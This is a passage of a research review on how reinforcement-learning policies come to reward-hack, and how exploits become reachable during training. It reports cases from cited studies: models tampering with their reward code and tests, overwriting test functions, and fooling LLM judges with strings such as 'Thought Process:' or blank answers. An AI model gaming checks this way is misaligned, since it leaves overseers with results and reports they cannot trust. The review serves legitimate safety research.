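4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

To see how much the tail matters, we can set c to 10 and compare a heavy tail, F̄(t) = t⁻³, with a light one, F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

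| Threshold t | Share of outputs raised above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

Both policies gain about 10 points of proxy reward. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting policy needed for this gain falls almost to zero as the threshold rises, but with the light tail it stays at about 10 nats.

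If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a vanishing KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same average true reward, so nearly all of its gain in proxy reward comes from error in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the example, the starting policy exceeds 1,000 points once in a billion outputs and a million points once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A training run would be more likely to find milder cases first, since one output in 8,000 exceeds 20 points. The policy would have to sample the extreme outputs to learn them, so they should appear as outliers in the reward log. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without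 limit during training.

Kwa and colleagues did produce the basic pattern in a run built for the purpose. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its answers contained huge numbers of them, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This exploit was easy to reach because every policy writes "the" and can add more gradually. Capping the reward would have prevented this, as they point out.

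Light tails are more reassuring, but only if the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as beta approaches zero. In one of their counterexamples without independence, the proxy has errors only when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and these errors average zero. Selecting for higher and higher proxy scores still drives the average true reward to zero, because the highest scores come from errors on mediocre outputs. An exploit class is a similar case, since its errors occur on outputs that fail the task.

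### What tail measurements can show

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 replies of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama replies looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings were heavy-tailed.

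Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also attacked Starling with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of GCG. The best string, the one at 1,340 nats, scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average reply. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty would be about 50 times the gain. The optimal policy would use the string only if beta were below about 0.002. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails. They could not search every string, however, and left open that a stronger search might find much higher scores.

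TOMPA is a stronger search, and its gibberish scored far above good answers. That weakens one part of the argument, because a modest best score from one gradient search is poor evidence that no extreme scores exist. But it doesn't show that the tails are heavy. TOMPA attacked different reward models with strings up to 15 times as long. More importantly, the tail that matters here depends on how probable high rewards are under the starting policy, and a search only looks for high rewards. A string that leads by 26.3 points at 20,480 nats is compatible with a light tail. If Starling's best string had led by that much, using it 1% of the time would have gained 0.26 points, still well below the penalty of 1.3.

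The two measurements miss the range that matters most for training. A sample of 16,000 replies covers surprisals up to about 10 nats, and the search produced a string at 1,340 nats. A training run of a million rollouts would also sample outputs with surprisals up to 14 nats, and a run of a billion would reach 21. An exploit between 10 and 21 nats could be too rare to appear in the sample and too ordinary for the search to come across. Importance sampling aimed at high rewards could estimate the probability of exploits in this range.

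### Whether a conservative start makes hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that staying close to a reference policy early on can increase reward hacking later. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on preference data with DPO, whose own beta controls how closely the model stays to its reference. The betas were 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models, and treated accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the true reward.

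Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, then subtracted the true figure from the proxy figure. They measured damage as the area under this gap over the run, counting only the parts where the gap was positive. The damage was 31.1 for the lowest beta, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They suggest that a high beta makes the policy's answers less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree, which makes those models easier to exploit.

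The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three numbers in random order have a one in six chance of being in increasing order. The gap was also negative for most of training, meaning that the true measure had grown more than the proxy. This is the opposite of hacking, and the damage score does not count it. For the lowest beta, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero.

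The paper's measurements don't support the proposed mechanism either. Entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions, and the most conservative one gained entropy during online training. A derivation in the appendix has entropy rising with beta, although the explanation in the main text requires it to fall. Beta also affected the strength of the online penalty, so the highest-beta run had both the most conservative start and a different penalty, and the result can't show which one mattered.

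In the threshold condition, p has to be measured on the policy that enters online training, because the online penalty measures distance from that policy. If earlier training made an exploit common, staying close to that policy gives no protection against it, however cautious the earlier training was. Sampling the DPO checkpoint would show whether this had happened, but knowing the beta used to train it would not.

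## How gradual change in the policy brings an exploit within reach

An exploit that is too rare to sample at step 0 may be common enough by step 300, because training changes what the policy writes. How likely this is depends mostly on whether the policy can reach the exploit through small changes, none of which lowers the reward.

### An exploit with four components

Suppose an exploit needs four components in the same output, and the starting policy includes each one independently in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts. All four then occur together with a probability of 10⁻¹², a surprisal of 27.6 nats, so a billion rollouts would contain 0.001 examples on average.

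Whether training can get there depends on which combinations raise the reward:

| What raises the reward | Average wait at the starting rates |
|---|---|
| Each component by itself | 1,000 rollouts per component |
| Two components together, but neither alone | 1 million rollouts per pair |
| Only the full set | 10¹² rollouts |
| Only the full set, while partial sets lower the reward | Over 10¹² rollouts, because training makes the components rarer |

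If each component earns reward on its own, GRPO can find and reinforce all four at the same time. Prime Intellect's planted word "Tuesday" spread from a similar rate in far fewer rollouts, so components that start at 0.1% could plausibly spread during a run of 50,000 rollouts. The full exploit comes within reach well before any component appears in most rollouts. Once each has risen from 0.1% to 10%, the probability of all four appearing together has risen from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, and the next 50,000 rollouts would contain about five examples.

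A reward model can easily reward each part of an exploit separately. For example, confident wording, invented citations, long lists and praise for the user may each raise the score on their own. A verifier that gives no credit until every test passes is more likely to reward only the complete exploit.

In that case, the run will almost surely miss the exploit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a graph-search task that the starting model could not solve even occasionally. None of the methods ever received a reward, and all ended with a success rate of zero. Two of them are designed to reward partial progress by completing unfinished answers many times and counting the successes, but this gives no signal when every completion fails. Training those two about five times longer made no difference. All four methods learned a version of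 the task that the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

If having only some of the components lowers the reward, training makes those components rarer. TOMPA's gibberish may be an example, since its replies scored badly when cut short. If each of the four components became ten times rarer, the full set would become 10,000 times rarer.

How hard an exploit is to reach depends more on the largest change the policy must make without a reward than on the number of components. An exploit with ten components that each earn reward is easier to reach than one with two components that earn reward only together.

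The figure of 10⁻¹² is also correct only if the components appear independently. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, writes the chance of completing a task as the product of the chances at each step, given the steps before it. These conditional chances can be much higher than the overall rates. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a plan to fool the checker, and each of the four components then appears with probability one half. The probability of all four appearing together is at least one in 160,000, about six million times higher than the estimate from measuring each component separately and multiplying the rates.

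An exploit's components can become more common through rewards for intermediate steps, learning on other prompts, side effects of unrelated learning, or trial and error within a single rollout.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a sequence of tasks in which each stage rewarded more serious cheating than the last. Early stages rewarded a language model for agreeing with a user's political views. A later stage let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, though they had never trained it to tamper with that code.

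After training on the curriculum, the model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed this. A helpful-only model that had skipped the curriculum never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, so by the rule of three its rate was probably below 0.003%. At that upper limit, 50,000 rollouts would contain about 1.5 examples on average, compared with about 69 at the rate seen after the curriculum. Retraining the model to avoid the early forms of cheating made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

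The result shows that rewarded steps can lead towards an exploit that a model would otherwise hardly ever try. But the researchers designed the stages to form a path, and the path through ordinary training environments may have gaps. The curriculum also stopped before the last step, so it shows how tampering became common enough to sample but doesn't show how it would have spread.

Later experiments have depended less on a designed path. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told a model about possible hacks and then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to hack the environments and then misbehaved in other ways that the training had not rewarded, including sabotage. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests without a curriculum. A curriculum is therefore one way to reach serious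 exploits, but some are close enough to the starting policy not to need one.

### Learning on other prompts

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for how much an update on one prompt changes what the policy writes for others. Suppose the policy samples output y for prompt x and receives advantage A. For a small learning rate η, the log-probability of some other output y′ for some other prompt x′ changes by about

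Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). When K is positive, rewarding y changes the weights in a way that also makes y′ more likely.

A single update may have a tiny effect. The four-component exploit comes within reach of a run of 50,000 rollouts once its surprisal falls from 27.6 nats to about 10.8. If learning on other prompts reduced the surprisal by 0.05 nats per step, that would take about 336 steps.

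This kind of transfer caused a training run in *Don't Peek at the Answer* to collapse. The run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The policy answered each problem eight times, and the reward went to the answers that matched the most common one. By the end, the policy answered "1" to almost every problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems for which "1" was correct.

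The paper's explanation for the collapse is that all prompts share the same weights. When "1" is the majority answer on some prompts, the update makes "1" more likely on every prompt. It then becomes the majority answer on more prompts, which reinforces it further. On a typical problem, "1" would have received no reward at the start because it was not the majority answer. It became a rewarded exploit only because the policy changed, so an audit that scored outputs once, using votes from the starting policy, would have missed it.

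Most verifiers don't depend on the policy in this way. Even so, training can reinforce an exploit on the few prompts where it is more common, and the exploit can then spread to others. Suppose that each of the four components appears in 10% of rollouts on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. The average rate of each is still 0.1%, but all four appear together with probability 10⁻⁴ on the favourable prompts, or 10⁻⁶ averaged over all prompts. That is a million times higher than the 10⁻¹² obtained by multiplying the average rates.

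### Side effects of other learning

A component can also become more common because it is part of another skill or style that training rewards, as "ocean" did when Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday". Basic competence may be the most important case. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* gives an example in its Countdown model. Before training, fewer than 3% of the model's outputs had a valid format. After 50 steps, the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts had risen from 22.8% to 59.6%, and its answers covered 33.7% of all valid solutions, up from 9.7%.

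Training rewarded correct answers, not a wide range of solutions, but many solutions became accessible because they all required the same basic skills. The same would apply to exploits. If an exploit requires a valid format, and training raises the rate of valid formats from 3% to nearly 100%, the exploit becomes about 33 times as likely, whatever else it requires.

Raising the length limit on rollouts can also bring an exploit within reach, without any change to the policy. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6% on the same problem set. An exploit that takes long reasoning to find may likewise be out of reach until the developers raise the limit or the policy learns to reason more briefly.

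### Trial and error inside one rollout

A model that acts over many turns can try something, see the result and try again before the rollout ends. Suppose an exploit needs four components, a rollout allows 500 attempts, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the next missing component. If the policy recognizes and keeps each component it finds, about 0.17% of rollouts will end with all four, or about 87 in a run of 50,000. If a single attempt had to produce all four at once, only one rollout in two billion would succeed, even with 500 attempts.

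*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) measured how models discover an exploit over a series of games. The models played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, with access to a simulated file system. One file contained the answer, and the software recorded a hack whenever a model read it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten consecutive games, and remembered the earlier games in each series.

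These models often played several games, with both wins and losses, before they first used the file. After that, they almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this setup. The weights stayed fixed, so the change in behaviour came entirely from what the models had in memory.

The repeated hacking that Roth and colleagues describe as "addictive" has a simpler explanation. Once a model has found the file, its location is in memory and reading it again takes little effort. Some series may also have been more likely to produce hacks from the start, so one hack would be a good predictor of another even if it didn't cause it.

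For training, the delay before the first hack matters more. An audit that sampled single games would have missed many hacks that appeared in later games, so an audit's samples should be as long as the planned run's rollouts and use the same tools and feedback. If a training rollout ends in a successful hack, GRPO reinforces the whole transcript, including the search that led to the hack. The policy may then search more readily in later rollouts, even though each starts with an empty memory.

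Roth and colleagues didn't train any models, and they planted the file where a model exploring its environment could find it. Repeated attempts would help much less with an exploit whose components give no visible sign of progress.

### Evidence that policies stay near their start

An exploit could come within reach by any of the four routes, but studies of correct answers suggest that large changes of this kind are fairly uncommon.

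In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long training, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but lost 175 that its starting model had solved. Every other model they compared also lost more questions than it gained overall.

The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841. After training, the model solved 5.7% of the questions it had previously failed and failed 6.8% of those it had previously solved. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one sample and not in the next. It is safer to conclude that few questions moved in either direction.

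The training method seems to matter. Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen model in two ways on the same dataset and gave each version 256 attempts per question. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gained 12 and lost 34. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on solutions it might never have written itself, whereas DAPO trains it only on its own rollouts.

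Some solutions that the policy never found also became less likely. Wu and colleagues took Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning for competition problems that neither the starting model nor a ProRL model had solved. On the 2024 AIME problems, the perplexity of this reasoning was 8.76 under the starting model and 14.91 under the ProRL model. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token, so the reasoning became about 0.53 nats less likely per token, or about 530 nats over 1,000 tokens.

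Nguyen and colleagues explain such losses with the same formula that describes helpful transfer. If K is negative, rewarding one output makes another less likely. Their training runs lowered the log-probability of the starting model's correct solutions to other problems. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when each had 256 attempts per problem.

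On Countdown, the early growth in variety also reversed. The share of valid solutions the model produced fell from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275. The late model found only 31% of the solutions it had found at step 50. Checking only the starting and final policies could therefore miss the period when exploits that depend on variety are easiest to sample.

The late model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started. Surprisal rose by 4.50 nats per token in the opening part of a solution and by only 0.28 in the rest. When the researchers supplied a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the late model's success rate by the chosen route rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model at step 50 succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the same kind of opening.

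An exploit could become dormant in the same way. It might disappear from ordinary samples because the policy no longer takes the first step, then return if a new prompt or a tool's output supplies that step. An analyst can check for this by writing the first step into the output and letting the policy continue.

### Why small steps can add up to a large change

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove a limit on how far one update moves the policy. They start from a target distribution that multiplies each output's probability under a reference policy by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and then rescales the total to one. The update fits the policy to this target. If the update is small enough, then

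KL(new policy ‖ current policy) ≤ (1 + o(1)) · KL(target ‖ current policy)

The o(1) term shrinks to zero as the target gets closer to the current policy, so the policy cannot move much further than the distance to its target. Runs without a KL penalty are also limited when steps are small, because methods such as GRPO clip the change in each token's probability. The KL divergence of one step is then at most of order ε², where ε is the clipping range.

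Both limits measure change from the current policy, and each update starts from a new one, so they don't limit the total distance from the starting policy after many updates. Suppose a component initially appears in 0.1% of rollouts, and each update raises its odds by 5%. After 142 updates, it appears in about half of all rollouts. If nothing else changes, no single update has a KL divergence above 0.0003 nats, and the divergences of all 142 add up to about 0.012 nats. The divergence between the first policy and the last is about 2.76 nats, more than 200 times that sum.

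This happens because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so many steps in the same direction produce a much larger total divergence than the sum of their individual divergences. Steps in random directions would mostly cancel, but a consistent reward for a component keeps them going the same way. If all four components followed this path independently, the full set would go from one rollout in 10¹² to about one in 16.

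A KL penalty tied to the starting policy measures the total change in the policy, but some recipes change the reference policy during the run. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL resets it periodically. After each reset, the penalty measures only the change since that reset.

Even a low total KL divergence doesn't rule out an exploit. In the run that collapsed to answering "1", the divergence stayed low because the exploit changed only the few tokens of the final answer and left most of the reasoning unchanged. A policy can also learn a short exploit without changing most of its weights. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged in the models they examined, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning, although limited numerical precision hides many small changes.

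### Problems that the starting policy did not solve

Some training runs do produce many successes that were missing from the starting policy's samples. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The starting and trained models each had up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems. The starting model failed on 43 problems, and the trained model solved 33 of those, or about 77%, compared with 5.7% for ProRL-1.5B-v2. The trained model failed on only one problem that the starting model had solved.

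The difference may come more from the tests than from how far the policies moved. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a success rate of about 1.2%, which is high enough for training to find and reinforce correct answers easily. Wu and colleagues allowed far more attempts in the ProRL comparison, so their unsolved questions were harder to begin with.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that only the trained model appeared to solve. The starting model solved some of them when it had more attempts or a longer limit, and in other cases the two models' answers differed only in form. These cases are not evidence that training brought anything new within reach.

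The 3,795 problems in *Don't Peek at the Answer* had passed an even weaker test, with no successes in eight attempts. That result puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 31%, and cumulative success on these problems later reached about 65%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes a related limit in training itself, which can distinguish only nine success rates, from 0/8 to 8/8, when it uses eight rollouts per problem.

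A cumulative figure can also rise without any learning. If it counts every problem solved at least once so far, a problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 63% chance of being counted after another 100 attempts. But the average success rate, also cumulative, reached about 49%. Repeated attempts alone are a harder way to explain that, so training probably made many of these problems much easier for the model.

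This improvement occurred even though the reward never used the correct answers. The reward depended on agreement among the policy's own answers, so a correct answer that was rare at first often received little reward. Some of the gain probably came from better reasoning learned on other problems. Learning on other problems could also make an exploit easier to reach.

### From correct answers to exploits

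These studies all count correct answers, and exploits differ from them in ways that push in both directions.

Exploits may be easier to reach than the results on newly solved questions suggest, because one exploit often works on many prompts. Each hard mathematics problem needs its own solution, but a policy that has learned to overwrite the tests on one programming problem can do the same on the next, so every success reinforces the same behaviour. Exploits of reward models may also have parts that each raise the reward on their own, whereas most of these studies gave no credit for a partly correct solution.

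The evidence that training can lose rare correct solutions also applies only to some exploits. A rare solution can disappear without lowering the reward when a more common one earns just as much. The same is true of an exploit on problems that the policy already solves honestly. On problems that it can't solve honestly, there may be no alternative that earns as much reward as the exploit.

Some exploits are probably harder to reach than correct answers. Wu and colleagues' perplexity figures suggest that the questions solved only after training had solutions close to what the starting model already wrote. On one benchmark of olympiad problems, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning had a surprisal under the starting model of about 0.50 nats per token for these newly solved questions, and about 1.79 for questions that neither the starting model nor the trained model solved. The gibberish string that Kwa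 and colleagues found had a surprisal of about 10 nats per token. If training seldom reached solutions at 1.79 nats per token, it is unlikely to drift to text so much further away unless the reward rises along the whole path. A fluent exploit whose components each earn reward could be closer to the starting policy than the solutions to any of the newly solved questions, so the low rate of newly solved questions is a poor reason to dismiss it.

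## Training runs that found, missed or were led to an exploit

The most direct evidence comes from runs whose reward had a known flaw, since correct answers are only a proxy for exploits. Some policies found the flaw by themselves, and some never used it. In other runs, researchers had already taught the policy about the exploit before the run began, on purpose or by accident.

### Exploits that policies found by themselves

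Wong and colleagues found that before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. The model learned the exploit after roughly 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the test function anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole stayed near 0%.

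In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used a perfect detector to remove every successful exploit from the updates, but the exploit rate still rose to 0.9%. Correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the updates, so training probably kept reinforcing the replacement.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a version of the Countdown puzzle as two Python files, both of which the models could rewrite. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other holds the test. Two of the eight models learned to exploit their ability to rewrite the files when trained directly with GRPO. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up doing so in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

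In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov report that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, reliably learned to exploit a varied set of coding environments, and then exploited environments they had not trained on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a non-coding example, a medical conversation environment that led Qwen3-4B to exploit a reward partly based on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

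### Runs that ended in empty or meaningless text

All the coding exploits are working programs, which a coding model might well write. The runs that ended in answers with no content matter more to an analyst with a list of strange strings.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four answers to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy's entire answer was "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and the judge accepted about 90% of all its answers.

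Training used an ordinary recipe, REINFORCE with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01. With normalized rewards, a reward advantage of one standard deviation would offset about 100 nats of KL divergence at that beta, so the penalty did almost nothing to stop the policy from learning such a short phrase.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the starting policy stopped after an opening phrase, but the change required was small, because many honest solutions begin with such a phrase and the policy only had to end its answer there. If the starting policy did this in one rollout in 10,000, the run's 120,000 rollouts would have included about 12 examples even if the rate never rose. Tiwari and colleagues' policy ended up doing nearly the same thing, answering every problem with a single opening sentence.

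Zhao and colleagues compiled their list of exploits after this run, when the collapsed policy's output led them to test ten short replies, including a colon and a blank space. On one of their benchmarks, the judge accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." slightly more often than "Thought process:" (70.5% against 67.0%), yet only 3% of the policy's answers were that sentence. The policy seems to have converged on an exploit that was easy to reach and worked well enough, which is another reason not to rank exploits by score.

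In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated a similar experiment with many random seeds. They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run had 8,000 rollouts (500 steps of 16) and counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. Five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Of the 13,190 wrong answers the judge accepted across these 20 runs, 88% were empty.

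In one MATH run, ordinary GRPO reached gibberish that the judge rewarded, without TOMPA's scrambled vocabulary. The policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, and then its answers shortened rapidly. At step 167, it answered a problem about divisors by repeating "AuthProvider" more than 30 times, and the judge accepted this. By step 170, the policy was writing nothing.

It is less clear that the reward led the policy to empty answers. The run would have contained about 5,300 more rollouts after the answers became empty, but the judge accepted only 200 empty answers, so it rejected about 96% of the policy's answers if the policy kept writing nothing. Some policies also collapsed without being rewarded for it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a second version of the judge to resist exploits, and it accepted only 74 empty answers in 20 runs. Two of the ten MATH policies trained with it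 still ended with very short answers.

Unstable training could explain both results. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about seven times the rate Wong and colleagues used with LoRA. Once every answer in a group is empty and the judge rejects them all, the advantages are zero and training no longer corrects the policy. In one GSM8K run, by contrast, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers out of 8,000, so the reward was sustaining the exploit.

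An unstable run can therefore jump to text that the starting policy would almost never write. Estimates based on the starting policy's probabilities do not account for such jumps, so using them to dismiss an exploit as unreachable also means assuming stable training.

Training against a reward model can also produce meaningless text. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) examined answers from runs with plain proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. In some, the policy had inserted high-scoring words and phrases into otherwise incoherent text, such as a string of technical and aerospace terms with hardly any meaning. If each added phrase raised the score a little, the policy could have learned to do this gradually. In a 2024 run, Kwa and colleagues' model filled its answers with "the", but they had designed the reward to have that effect.

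### When the search and the training disagree

Li and colleagues also searched for exploits before training, which allows a rare direct comparison of search and training. They took the continuations of up to seven tokens that a judge model would be most likely to write in the answer slot, and kept those that turned a "no" into a "yes". They tested these strings on several judges and used three of those judges as rewards.

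| Judge | Wrong MATH answers accepted when at least one string replaced them | Result of GRPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | Five of ten runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% | All five runs collapsed, with about half of all outputs wrong but accepted |

For the last two judges, the search results were a poor guide to what happened in training. Omni-Judge had looked highly vulnerable, but the strings that fooled it mostly contained the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat. The small policy never wrote them, so the search result was a false positive for this training recipe. General-Verifier had looked almost perfectly safe, but during training the policy wrote truncated solutions with no answer, and General-Verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it.

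General-Verifier's good result reflected a narrow search. Li and colleagues never ran the search against that judge and tested it only with strings found using other models. Zhao and colleagues had found that General-Verifier accepted a single blank space in place of an answer on 66.8% of MATH problems. Trying a few empty or unfinished answers by hand would have given an analyst a warning that testing thousands of searched strings did not.

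The false positive was also avoidable. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special marker, a role name or a word such as "answer" or "yes" from a separate set. The success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B, because ordinary text worked there too, even "Okay" followed by a comma. Checking whether ordinary text triggers the same flaw would therefore have predicted which of these two judges the policy would exploit, although two judges are a small sample.

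Li and colleagues argue that a policy could plausibly write their strings because the strings have low perplexity, between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient searches. But a perplexity of 100 is 4.6 nats per token, or about 32 nats for seven tokens, which makes the string too improbable for any normal run to sample. They also measured perplexity with a different model from the run's policy and a different prompt, which asked for the final step of a solution.

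### Runs that missed the exploit

EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on its 26 exploit types. In one example run, exploiting grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that growth came from honest but buggy programs that passed the weaker tests.

A model that is able to exploit a task may still rarely do so unless asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3's propensity to exploit is slow to change.

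Yet Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, learned its exploit in about 100 steps, probably because the environments differed. Wong and colleagues used one loophole that worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI divided its problems among many exploit types, so learning one type helped on only a few problems.

The seven failures in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* have a different cause. The first flawed rewards gave points for coloured tiles, which a good player collects anyway, and exploiting these rewards earned only about 0.03 or 0.04 points more than playing well. Better play was the easiest way to increase the reward, and training raised the share of games the model won from 57.5% to 66.5% with one of these rewards and to 68% with another.

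For the sixth run, the author gave more weight to letters in the wrong place and added up the reward over all turns, so longer games gave more reward. The advantage of exploiting rose to about 1.2 points. The average game then lengthened to 6.00 turns and returned to 3.75, which the author interprets as an exploit that appeared and disappeared. But the reported averages of 5.38, 6.00 and 3.75 turns all match multiples of one-eighth, so each may come from a single group of eight games with the same secret word, and a hard word would produce the same figures without an exploit.

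The runs were also short. Each had 100 groups of eight games, or 800 rollouts, about a thirtieth of what Qwen3-4B needed to learn to replace its tests.

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, six of the eight models never adopted an exploit when trained directly with GRPO, although all eight had the same loophole and exploiting it earned full marks. Either these six policies hardly ever sampled a working exploit, or they sampled one and training did not reinforce it enough. To find out which, researchers would have to introduce the exploit into the policy and check whether training reinforces it.

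### Runs that researchers led to an exploit

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues prepared such a dataset and, almost by accident, included examples of an exploit. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed because o4-mini had tampered with the test when it could not solve the puzzle.

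After fine-tuning on this data, the models still had exploit rates near zero, but several learned to exploit within 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had never exploited without the contaminated data, reached a rate of 96.3%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions from the data and repeated the same training, Qwen's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause.

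In other models the exploit rate stayed low, near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To test whether more contamination would change this, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and trained three small models on each set. The table gives approximate exploit rates during the GRPO training that followed.

| Exploits in the fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
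|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

Models adopted the exploit sooner when exploits made up a higher share of the solutions, and the two Qwen models also ended with a higher exploit rate. Llama-3.2-3B's exploit rate stayed below 20% with about 190 exploits among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000. The proportion of exploits seems to matter more than their number, although the two datasets also differ in how much honest practice they provide.

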